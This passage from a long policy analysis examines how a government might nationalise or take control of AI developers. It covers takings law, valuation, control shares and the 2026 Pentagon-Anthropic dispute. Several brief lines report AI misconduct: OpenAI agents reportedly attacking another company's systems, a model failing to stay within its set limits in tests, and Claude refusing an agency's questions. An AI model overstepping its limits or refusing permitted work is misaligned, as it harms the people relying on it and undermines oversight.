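The directors might also have consented under pressure. Techdirt's *With Intel, Trump Continues His Race To Violate Every Clause* argues that the government's purchase of Intel stock was a taking, because President Trump had publicly attacked the company's chief executive and the government paid $20.47 a share when the market price was $24.80. On 433.3 million shares, the discount was about $1.9 billion. The argument has some merit, since Intel was relying on money the government had already promised. But courts seldom treat a signed agreement as a seizure, and a company that makes concessions to avoid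 a worse outcome may find it hard to prove it had no choice.

### British and European law

British law gives owners weaker protection. Parliament can set the terms of a nationalisation by statute. Owners who object usually rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions but does not mention compensation.

The leading case is Lithgow v. United Kingdom, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1986. Britain had nationalised its main aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977. It based compensation on what their shares would have been worth on average in the six months to February 1974, just before the Labour government that planned the nationalisation took office. This kept the threat of nationalisation from lowering the price. But consumer prices had risen more than 70 per cent by 1977, and the owners got no adjustment for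 inflation or for any growth in their companies.

The court upheld the payments. It held that compensation must normally be reasonably related to the value of the property, but that economic reform or social justice can justify paying less than full market value. It said it would overrule a legislature's judgment only if that judgment was "manifestly without reasonable foundation".

A valuation date three years in the past could cost an AI developer's owners most of the company's value. If the company was worth 20 in the base period and 200 on the day of the takeover, they would receive only 20. Under Lithgow, a court might not accept so large a gap, because the payment must still be reasonably related to the company's value. But a British government would have a better chance of defending it than an American one, which must pay the value on the date of the taking.

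Northern Rock's shareholders received nothing for their shares. In September 2007 the bank could no longer borrow enough to finance its lending, and the Bank of England gave it emergency loans. Parliament nationalised it in February 2008 and told the valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn its support. He concluded that the shares were worthless. The shareholders argued that the bank's assets were greater than its debts and that it had only been short of cash. The English courts rejected their case, and in 2012 the European Court of Human Rights dismissed it as unfounded.

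Northern Rock's shareholders could not charge the state for value that depended on the state's loans, much as the owner in Cors could not charge the government for value that the government's own demand had created. But the valuer had to assume that support had ended when it had not, and a solvent bank that is short of cash may be worth a good deal if somebody lends to it. The same rule would be harsh on an AI developer that had sound long-term prospects but needed public money for a few months.

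### What treaties could add for foreign shareholders

The European Convention also refers to the general principles of international law, but the judges in Lithgow held that only foreign owners can rely on those principles. Foreign owners may also have rights under investment treaties, in which governments promise to pay full market value if they expropriate each other's investors. Many treaties let investors take claims to international arbitrators instead of national courts. The treaties often also base compensation on the value just before the takeover and exclude any change caused by news that it was coming.

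Whether a shareholder could use such a treaty depends on its nationality. GIC, a Singaporean state fund that has invested in Anthropic, could look to Singapore's trade agreement with the United States, which allows arbitration. SoftBank, a Japanese group and one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, has no comparable agreement. An American shareholder could not use either country's treaties, so two investors with identical shares might have different rights.

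Treaties add less protection when a government bans something. The Canadian company Methanex claimed about $970 million from the United States after California banned a petrol additive made from its product, methanol. Arbitrators rejected the claim in 2005, partly because California had acted for a public purpose and had not promised the company not to regulate the additive. Recent American treaties also let the United States take measures it considers necessary for its essential security, and it would almost certainly rely on that exception if it seized an AI developer.

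## What would an AI developer be worth on the day it was taken?

Anthropic's shares closed at $121.04 on 3 December 2026, which valued the company at $1.62 trillion, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026). A few weeks earlier, private investors had invested in OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. American courts normally award fair market value on the date of a taking, so a dispute over compensation would start from figures like these. But a government that paid market value might not receive everything investors had paid for.

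### The latest valuations

Anthropic filed for its share sale on 26 October and marketed it at a reported target valuation of $1.4 trillion. On 18 November it priced the shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78 (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (News, 2026) puts the company's value at about $1.4 trillion at that price. The more common figure of $1.5 trillion includes employees' stock options and restricted shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

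The December figure of $1.62 trillion uses a smaller share count than the $1.5 trillion figure. Dividing $1.62 trillion by the closing price gives about 13.4 billion shares, while dividing $1.5 trillion by $83 gives about 18.1 billion. The difference probably consists of options, restricted shares and notes that lenders can convert into stock. The table applies both counts to the prices in CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* and the two reports of closing prices.

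| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value at 13.4 billion shares | Value at 18.1 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $1.11 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| 19 November, first close | $97.17 | $1.30 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| 25 November, day's low | $73.85 | $0.99 trillion | $1.33 trillion |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $1.62 trillion | $2.19 trillion |

A government taking the whole company would have to pay everyone who had a right to its shares, so the last column is closer to the likely cost, minus what option holders would have paid to exercise their options. The choice of date affects the total even more than the choice of share count. On the smaller count, a takeover at the low of 25 November would have cost about $630 billion less than one at the close eight days later, although Anthropic published no quarterly results as a listed company in between.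 A court or legislature could not have used an average price over several months, because Anthropic's shares had traded for only two weeks.

OpenAI has no daily price because it delayed its share sale. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, it first hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but scaled back its plans as AI shares fell and closed the first $11 billion at $1.25 trillion. Investors had valued it at $852 billion in March. The $11 billion bought less than 1 per cent of the company, so the price is good evidence of what a small stake would fetch but much weaker evidence of what someone would pay for the whole company.

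### What a takeover might fail to capture

Some of Anthropic's value would pass to a new owner intact. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the share sale brought in about $79 billion more. A government that bought the company would get back most of that money, more than a tenth of the December price.

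The state would be less certain of acquiring the staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, and thezvi calculates that its revenue over the previous year was more than $6.6 million per employee. At the December price, the market valued the company at about $300 million per employee. Investors were paying mostly for models that the present staff had yet to build. Schneier on Security expects the existing models to lose their value within months as newer ones appear. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among its risks.

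Schneier on Security's plan would put researchers on civil service pay and let anyone who objected leave. The government might be able to afford this after a collapse, when the shares were cheap. At the December price, it would be paying for the researchers' future work while giving them a reason to leave.

Much of the computing capacity Anthropic uses belongs to other companies. capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces several of the arrangements through other companies' filings. Anthropic had signed a twenty-year lease on a Kentucky campus that had not yet been delivered, and it was leasing Google-made chips from a separate company set up to own them. SpaceX supplied capacity for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. By October, Anthropic expected to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times'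 *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If the notice clause still applied after that expansion, a government could take over Anthropic and lose a large part of its computing capacity three months later. To prevent that, it would have to negotiate with SpaceX or use emergency powers against it too.

Anyone who bought Anthropic would also take on its commitments to suppliers. A News puts those for computing and infrastructure at about $895 billion, of which about $70 billion was due within twelve months. The total equals roughly thirteen years of revenue at the company's third-quarter 2026 rate. Thezvi cites Wall Street Journal figures showing that about $450 billion of it is for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts that Anthropic can't cancel.

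The share price already reflects the $895 billion in commitments, so subtracting them from it would be a mistake. Investors knew about the commitments when they bought, and expected the computing to earn more than it cost. Suppose a computing contract costs 100 and brings in 130 of revenue if the company sells as much as it can. The contract then adds 30 to the company's value. If a new owner restricts sales for safety reasons and revenue falls to 60, the contract reduces the company's value by 40. A government that intended to slow the company down could therefore pay for the contract's expected profit and then lose money on it.

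The state could take only the models and leave the supply contracts with the old company. But that company would then have no product to sell, and suppliers such as Amazon and Google would bear much of the loss.

### Revenue depends on permission to deploy

A developer earns nothing from a model it cannot release, and safety problems repeatedly delayed OpenAI's work during 2026. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked another company's systems. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model had not reliably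 stayed within its set limits in internal tests.

A short delay can be expensive because models go out of date quickly. Suppose a new model would earn 10 a month for ten months, until a rival's next release makes it obsolete. If a safety review holds it back for three months and the rival keeps to its schedule, the model earns 70 instead of 100.

These decisions show that a finished model may be worth much less than its technical ability suggests. Because OpenAI made them itself, they don't show what investors would lose if a government withheld permission. Their effect on OpenAI's valuation is hard to isolate. OpenAI obtained a lower valuation in November than it had sought, but Hindustan Times attributes the change in mood to worries about spending on data centres and about new obstacles to building them after the midterm elections.

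On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety. Investors who bought after that accepted some risk of delay. Thezvi reads the prospectus as more cautious. On that reading, Anthropic is committed to outside evaluators but unwilling to slow down much unless its rivals do too.

If the government was buying an AI company and also had to approve the release of its models, the owners would suspect it of withholding approval to lower the price. Suppose a company is worth 100 if it can release its new model and 60 if it cannot. Under American law the government would probably owe 60 if it had a genuine safety reason to block the release under a rule that applied to every developer, and something closer to 100 if it planned to release the model itself. The parties could therefore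 agree on every figure in the accounts and still differ by 40 on the price, because they disagreed about why the government had blocked the release.

### How the threat of a takeover affects the price

The share price may also include a discount for the takeover itself. Let V be the value of the company if nobody expected a takeover, p the probability of one, and c the fraction of V that investors expect to receive if it happens. An investor has a probability of 1 − p of keeping something worth V and a probability of p of receiving cV, so the price is:

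(1 − p)V + pcV = V(1 − p(1 − c))

If a developer would be worth V with no risk of a takeover, and investors see a 20 per cent chance of one and expect compensation of half of V, its market price is 0.9V. If they expect no compensation, the price falls to 0.8V. If they expect full compensation, it stays at V however likely the takeover is.

Now suppose the government promises to pay the market price. The price and the payment then depend on each other, but only one price is consistent with the promise. If the shares trade at 0.9V, a buyer has an 80 per cent chance of holding something worth V and a 20 per cent chance of being paid 0.9V, which together are worth 0.98V. Investors therefore bid the price up to 0.98V. This raises the promised payment, which makes the shares worth 0.996V, and so on until the price reaches V. If P is the price, then P = (1 − p)V + pP, and the only solution is P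 = V. Investors who expect to be paid the market price therefore expect c to be 1, and the discount disappears.

The exception is a takeover that everyone regards as certain. If p equals 1, the equation becomes P = P, which any price satisfies, so the market would have no independent value on which to base the payment.

The formula assumes that investors agree on the probabilities and don't demand extra return for bearing risk, and that the government pays promptly. It also assumes that V stays the same when the threat appears, which it won't if worried staff leave or customers switch to a rival.

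The formula also assumes that a takeover is equally likely whether the company succeeds or fails. That is doubtful for AI, since a government would have most reason to seize a developer that had just made a major breakthrough. Suppose a company will be worth 300 if its next model succeeds and 100 if it fails, with equal chances, so V is 200. The government takes over only after a success, and then 40 per cent of the time, so p is still 0.2. If it pays 100, half of V, the shares are worth 160 today, compared with 180 under the formula, because the company investors lose is worth 300 rather than the average of 200.

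In this example, a promise to pay the market price removes the discount only if the government uses the price from after the success becomes known. If it uses the price from before the model was finished, the shares are worth 175, still 25 below V. Britain used such an early valuation date when it nationalised its aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977.

No one can reliably measure this discount in current prices. In the autumn, President Trump rejected nationalising the laboratories, so investors may think a takeover very unlikely. A 2 per cent chance of a takeover that paid owners half the value of their shares would lower the price by 1 per cent, or about $16 billion for Anthropic. CNA reported that the shares were on course to add far more than that, about $140 billion, on 3 December alone.

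### Could the government take only the votes?

A control share carries decisive votes or the right to appoint directors but little or no claim on profits. Anthropic, which has five classes of stock, has separated control from profit more completely than most companies, according to the cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
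|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
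| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, to balance profit against its public purpose. Founder LLC holds the only Class F share, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how it votes. Whoever held the Class T and Class F shares could choose the entire board.

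In November, nine days before trading began, *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) suggested that the government might seize only the shares that give control. The Constitution requires the government to pay for what it takes, but doesn't require it to take the whole company. Porcaro first considers a company with 100 million ordinary shares at $2 each. Taking all of them would cost $200 million, while taking 51 per cent would give the government control for $102 million. If the votes are in separate shares with no claim on profits, the government may not have to pay for any share of the profits.

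By the same reasoning, control of Meta would cost more. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 per cent of its votes, and his shares also carry about 13 per cent of its economic value, which a government would have to pay for.

Porcaro accepts that control of Anthropic has value, but he thinks the payment might be far below $1.4 trillion and that the other shareholders would have a surprisingly weak case. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can put its public purpose ahead of the highest return to shareholders. The company also warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests.

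### How much would control cost?

The founders and the trust would ask for what a private buyer would pay to control one of the world's most capable AI companies. Porcaro notes that Alphabet's non-voting shares trade only slightly below its ordinary voting shares. That small discount is the price of a vote without control, because Alphabet's founders and other leaders hold shares with ten votes each, so an outside investor's vote rarely decides anything. A rival such as Google or Microsoft might pay far more for a say over Anthropic's entire board.

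How much more the two shares would be worth depends on what the buyer could do with control. The new controller could direct more than $200 billion of Anthropic's cash, but the directors it appointed would still have to consider the other shareholders and could not simply hand the money over. If control were worth 1 per cent of the company at the December price, the two shares would cost about $16 billion. At 20 per cent, they would cost $324 billion. As with the requisitioned tug, the owners could charge only what other bidders would have paid, with nothing added for the government's special need.

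If the owners cannot lawfully sell the shares to an outsider, there may be no other bidders. A court would then have to choose between a very low figure and some estimate of the harm, most of which would fall on people who owned neither share.

Those people are the holders of Class A and Class N stock, who own nearly all the economic value. Suppose the company is worth 100, the government pays 5 for control, and the other shares then fall to 60. The government pays only the 5 if their holders have no claim, but 45 in total if a court decides that it has in effect taken the lost value as well.

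Porcaro thinks the shareholders' case would be stronger if the government shut the company down and weaker if it ran the business much as before. The government could add that the shareholders never had control, so it had taken none from them. This is a good answer to a shareholder who merely dislikes the new directors, but it is much less convincing if the government uses its votes to obtain models for its own agencies without paying a normal price. Anthropic told investors that it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose, but accepting that balance did not mean agreeing to supply the armed forces for free. In that case the government would probably owe something for using the business, as the Army did for using the Kimball family's laundry.

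The company's value also depends on who controls it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the seven founders kept roughly 240 million Class A shares after the sale, including options. At the December price, each founder's holding is worth about $29 billion. The founders can outvote the other shareholders, but a decision that halved the share price would cost each of them more than $14 billion. A government holding only the two control shares would lose nothing directly, so investors would face a quite different risk from the one they had accepted.

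Taking the two shares would not oblige the staff to stay either. Many employees own stock, and a fall in its price would give them less reason to stay. The founders' departure could also reduce the government's votes. Thezvi reads the prospectus as transferring the founders' power to the trust once enough of them have left, so the Class F share might lose its special votes if they resigned after a seizure. The government would still appoint most of the board through Class T.

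Others may also be able to limit the trust's power. In 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). thezvi writes that under the new structure, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This makes the Class T share worth less on its own and gives the government a reason to take both shares at the same time.

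Porcaro's method looks cheapest when the government intends to change very little. A government that wanted a say in the company's decisions in case of danger might get it for a small fraction of the company's value. If it redirected the company's computing or stopped its sales, it would cause most of the losses that a full purchase would have paid for, and it could face years of lawsuits over them.

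### OpenAI's nonprofit

According to Porcaro, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI appoints its whole board and holds 26 per cent of its stock. At the November valuation, that stake was worth about $325 billion. A government that took the nonprofit's entire interest would have to pay roughly that sum, plus anything a court added for control, and the money would go to a charity rather than to founders or investors.

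The government might try to take only the right to appoint directors and leave OpenAI's nonprofit with its stock. That would be closer to Porcaro's proposal, but the nonprofit would have a stronger complaint than Anthropic's trust, whose trustees have no financial loss of their own to claim. The nonprofit would lose its power to protect its mission, and if the government's directors lowered OpenAI's value by 40 per cent, it would also lose about $130 billion on its shares.

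The nonprofit's control also depends on an October 2025 agreement with state attorneys general. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement in the event that its structure made a public share sale difficult. If a change moved the nonprofit's votes into a separate share, control would be easier to price on its own and perhaps cheaper for the state to take.

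## Who would have the stronger hand in bargaining over an AI takeover?

The owners of an AI developer would have a strong bargaining position if their company could prosper without the government's goodwill, and a weak one if the government could get what it wanted without buying them out. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 gives some evidence on both points, although neither side proposed a sale.

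### A simple bargaining model

What each side would face without a deal sets the limits on the price. Within those limits, the price tends to favour the side that loses less from delay, because that side can wait for a better offer.

In 1869 Lord Granville threatened to send the Hudson's Bay Company's title to a court, and invented figures can illustrate how such a threat affects bargaining. Suppose the company had a 30 per cent chance of winning £1 million from Canada, each side would spend £50,000 on the case, and Canada would lose £200,000 while it waited for a judgment.

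| If the case goes to court (invented figures) | Company | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Expected award (30 per cent of £1 million) | Receives £300,000 | Pays £300,000 |
| Legal costs | Pays £50,000 | Pays £50,000 |
| Cost of delay | None | Loses £200,000 |
| Fallback | £250,000 ahead | £550,000 behind |

Any price between £250,000 and £550,000 is better for both sides than going to court, and splitting the £300,000 range evenly gives a price of £400,000. If Canada is more impatient than the company, the price will be higher. In the standard model, where the two sides take turns making offers, a company that is a third as impatient as Canada gets three-quarters of the range, which makes the price £475,000.

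If both sides are too confident, there may be no price they would both accept. A company that thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning will want at least £650,000, while Canada will pay no more than £350,000 if it thinks the company's chance is 10 per cent.

An AI developer's owners can usually fall back on keeping the company private, but the government can lower what it is worth to them. If the company is worth 100 to its owners and 120 to the government, splitting the difference gives a price of 110. If official pressure makes it worth only 70 to the owners, the price falls to 95. An American court would try to ignore a fall in value caused by the plan to take the company, but that won't help owners who agree to sell before going to court.

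### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

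Anthropic could afford to give up its agreement with the Pentagon, which was worth at most about $100 million a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) puts the company's annualized revenue in February at $14 billion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had "many other vendors".

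Hegseth could have ended the contract there, but he threatened Anthropic with worse consequences if it refused. If the company did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both essential and a danger to national security.

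Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. This ban endangered Anthropic much more than losing the contract. The company feared losing at least half its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns.

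Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two separate laws, but the talks continued. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March, then struck down the first designation and the ban on contractors in August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. The law behind that designation concerns sabotage by an adversary, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

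The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think this act required a bad motive. It was enough that the Pentagon reasonably feared Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The majority noted that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had given a similar incident little weight, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 act, too, required malicious intent.

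As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Hegseth's ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors no longer applies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that "the government only had to win once" to create risks for Anthropic and its users. If Anthropic had a 60 per cent chance of winning each case, and the results were independent, its chance of winning both would have been only 36 per cent.

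Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

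Neither side got what it had asked for in February. The Pentagon never obtained unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic lost its military business. But Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order, and by May Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. The threat to the company's survival was less serious than Anthropic had feared, partly because Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month.

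### What the government can use

Federal contracts give the government little leverage over a company of Anthropic's size. Apart from the Pentagon agreement, the Congressional Research Service found only one federal contract with Anthropic in the public spending database, for $18,960. A supply chain designation is more powerful because it can scare away other customers. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, so if it can use a designation to exclude Anthropic because Claude might refuse an order, it may be able to exclude any other developer for the same reason.

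Seventeen former national security officials argued in an October court filing that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

Export controls worked faster. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic turned both off for everyone until the department lifted the order on 30 June. At May's rate, the company's revenue over those eighteen days would have been about $2.3 billion. If losing the models cost it even a tenth of that, the order did more financial damage than cancelling the entire Pentagon agreement. The order also had a drawback for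 the United States, since other countries reportedly renewed their efforts to rely less on American technology.

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The Act might help the government obtain a model that already exists, but it is less suited to ordering a new one. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former employee of a frontier laboratory, points out that officials could not specify a retrained model in technical terms. They could demand an equally capable model that never refused an order, but nobody fully understands how changing one of these traits affects the other.

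Investigations and lawsuits can lower a company's value before anyone proves wrongdoing. In jhallard's scenario, investigations and threats of nationalisation reduce a developer's valuation until it grants board seats in exchange for a rescue. But the federal government does not control every case, so it could not promise to end them all as part of a deal. On 16 November, for example, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

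Even within the federal government, officials disagreed about Anthropic. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its ban, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to use an earlier Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. In September, Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company. These divisions help a developer find friendlier officials, but they also make any official's promise less reliable.

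### What the developers can use

A developer's strongest protection may be that the government cannot force its researchers to do good work. They can easily move to another laboratory, because California does not enforce agreements that keep employees from joining a competitor. Many of the most senior researchers are already rich. jhallard imagines that after the government forces a laboratory to retrain a model, the staff do not strike, but they work fewer late nights and write more memos to protect themselves. In this scenario, three or four important people leave within a month, disrupting several other teams.

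This is one former employee's thought experiment, but it describes a real problem for a buyer. Researchers keep much of a laboratory's knowledge in their heads, such as which experiments failed and what to do when a training run goes wrong. A government could seize the code and model weights and still be unable to build a competitive successor model.

Pressure on the company can therefore cost the government as much as it saves. In the earlier example, pressure reduced the company's value to its owners from 100 to 70. If it also drives away enough staff to reduce the company's value to the government from 120 to 90, the price falls from 110 to 80, and the government pays 30 less for a company worth 30 less to it.

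The shareholders may not receive the value of this protection, because the researchers may keep it. If the researchers demand 15 to stay after a takeover, the most the government will pay for the shares falls from 120 to 105. The government also has some influence over individual researchers, because it could delay their visas or require security clearances that only some of them can obtain.

A developer gains some leverage when federal agencies rely on its model, mostly because it can withhold future versions. Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a Claude model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. But Anthropic could refuse to supply the next one, and jhallard expects a model to fall behind the best commercial systems within about three months.

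In May, Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that the White House was moving towards reconciliation with Anthropic because it needed the company's most advanced models. But the Pentagon kept replacing Claude. It had given itself 180 days from 5 March to do so, and in September *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified work. The Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic leverage for about seven months.

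The Pentagon could do this because Anthropic had competitors. By early May it had agreed with seven other companies to use their systems on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. But these competitors may have been less accommodating than Hegseth suggested. OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast. Amodei had dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", so the two companies' terms may differ in ways that matter. If they are nearly the same, the Pentagon accepted many of the limits from OpenAI that it had refused to accept from Anthropic.

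Competition also reduces what the government gains from a takeover. Buying one developer would not give it control of the most capable AI if the next breakthrough came from another company. Developers could also argue that disrupting an American laboratory would help China catch up. jhallard estimated the American lead at about seven months in early 2026. If that is right, a takeover that delayed the leading laboratory's work by six months could eliminate most of the lead, unless other American companies maintained it.

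A public share sale might add political protection, since many voters would lose money in a takeover that paid shareholders little. There was a hint of this on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Emil Michael said on CNBC that the company was still a supply chain risk, when its shares were already falling. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Steve Bannon, a prominent Trump ally, complained about the timing and said the administration needed to "tighten up" its messaging.

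One remark is weak evidence that small shareholders have influence, and they may own only a small part of the company. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion. At $83 a share, that is about 980 million shares, or 7 per cent of the company on the smaller share count. Large funds probably bought many of them. Small shareholders would have more influence if pension funds held large amounts of the stock. The founders and early investors have far more to lose and would be easier to portray as people who did not need the money.

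### Gradual control instead of purchase

A government may decide it doesn't need to buy an AI developer. Anthropic would cost about $1.6 trillion at the December price, and the government could get much of the control it wants through inspections, release rules, export controls and priority for defence orders. Few of these measures would require compensation, and officials could add more as their concerns grew.

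This process has already begun on a voluntary basis. On 3 December, the companies that had signed the White House accord, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

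Time may also favour the government, because developers are trying to automate their own research. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to control by force. If it came to depend on fifteen executives and a largely automated research system, the government could use its influence over the executives and worry less about resignations. jhallard calls this outcome "nationalization by patience" and thinks it may be the most likely in the long run. However, nobody knows how much of the researchers' judgement can be automated, and a developer that needed fewer employees might also need less from the government.

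The main objection to gradual control is that it can impose a large loss without compensation. Five measures that each reduce a company's value by 8 per cent reduce it by about 34 per cent in total. Courts that looked at each measure separately would see only a modest loss, so the government might never clearly owe shareholders compensation.

This objection is convincing when the government gets to use a company's models or computing for less than they are worth, since it would have to pay if it took the same things openly. The objection is much weaker for safety testing and audits, which a government could reasonably require no matter who owned the company.

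Gradual control can also make it unclear who is responsible. If government-approved auditors pass a model and it then causes a disaster, the company can blame the auditors, and officials can reply that the company built it. The East India Company's shareholders had a similar worry in 1833, when ministers refused to give them a way to publicize disputes with the Board of Control. A purchase would at least make clear that the government was in charge.

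Gradual control costs the Treasury less than a purchase, but it may not cost the country less. If investors fear further restrictions, they will demand higher returns, and developers may struggle to pay for the computing they have ordered. The government could then have to guarantee those contracts to prevent a wider financial crisis, which would make it responsible for the developers' debts to suppliers even though it had avoided paying shareholders.

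Even so, a government that is unsure what it needs will probably choose gradual control, since it can reverse an export order in eighteen days but could not easily undo a purchase. A purchase makes more sense if the government wants to direct the company's research for years and needs the staff to cooperate.

### What an emergency would change

An emergency makes delay more harmful to the government, which should raise the price. Suppose a company is worth 100 to its owners, and a war increases its value to the government from 120 to 200. If the two sides split the gain from a sale evenly, the price rises from 110 to 150.

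That result changes if Congress has passed a law that lets the government take the company first and settle the payment later. The government no longer has to wait, so the owners cannot profit from its urgency. A court setting the payment would also ignore the extra value that came from the government's wartime need. If both sides expect the court to award 100, and each would spend 5 on the case, they should settle between 95 and 105. Without such a law, a president who seized the company might have to give it back, as Truman had to return the steel mills, and the owners would keep most of their bargaining power.

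Courts may also become more reluctant to interfere. When the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict" (both quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. The war therefore increased the Pentagon's need for Claude while making it harder for Anthropic to get quick help from a court.

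Anthropic would have found it hard to exploit that need in any case. Trump had warned it to be helpful during the phase-out or face the "Full Power of the Presidency", with civil and criminal consequences. A company that withheld its models from soldiers during a war, or threatened to, would also risk losing public support and some of its own staff. But other employees might leave if it cooperated. Researchers who objected to autonomous weapons in peacetime might still object during a war, and no emergency law could make them do their best work.

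Bargaining power depends largely on the kind of emergency. If the government urgently needs a model, that need gives the developer bargaining power. If the model itself has caused the emergency, the government can ban it, probably without paying compensation, and may not need to buy anything. In a financial crisis, the developer may need a deal more urgently than the government does. For example, a company might be worth 100 with an emergency loan but only 20 if nobody lends to it by the end of the week. If the government is the only possible lender, it could demand most of the difference.

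## How could a settlement with AI investors be structured?

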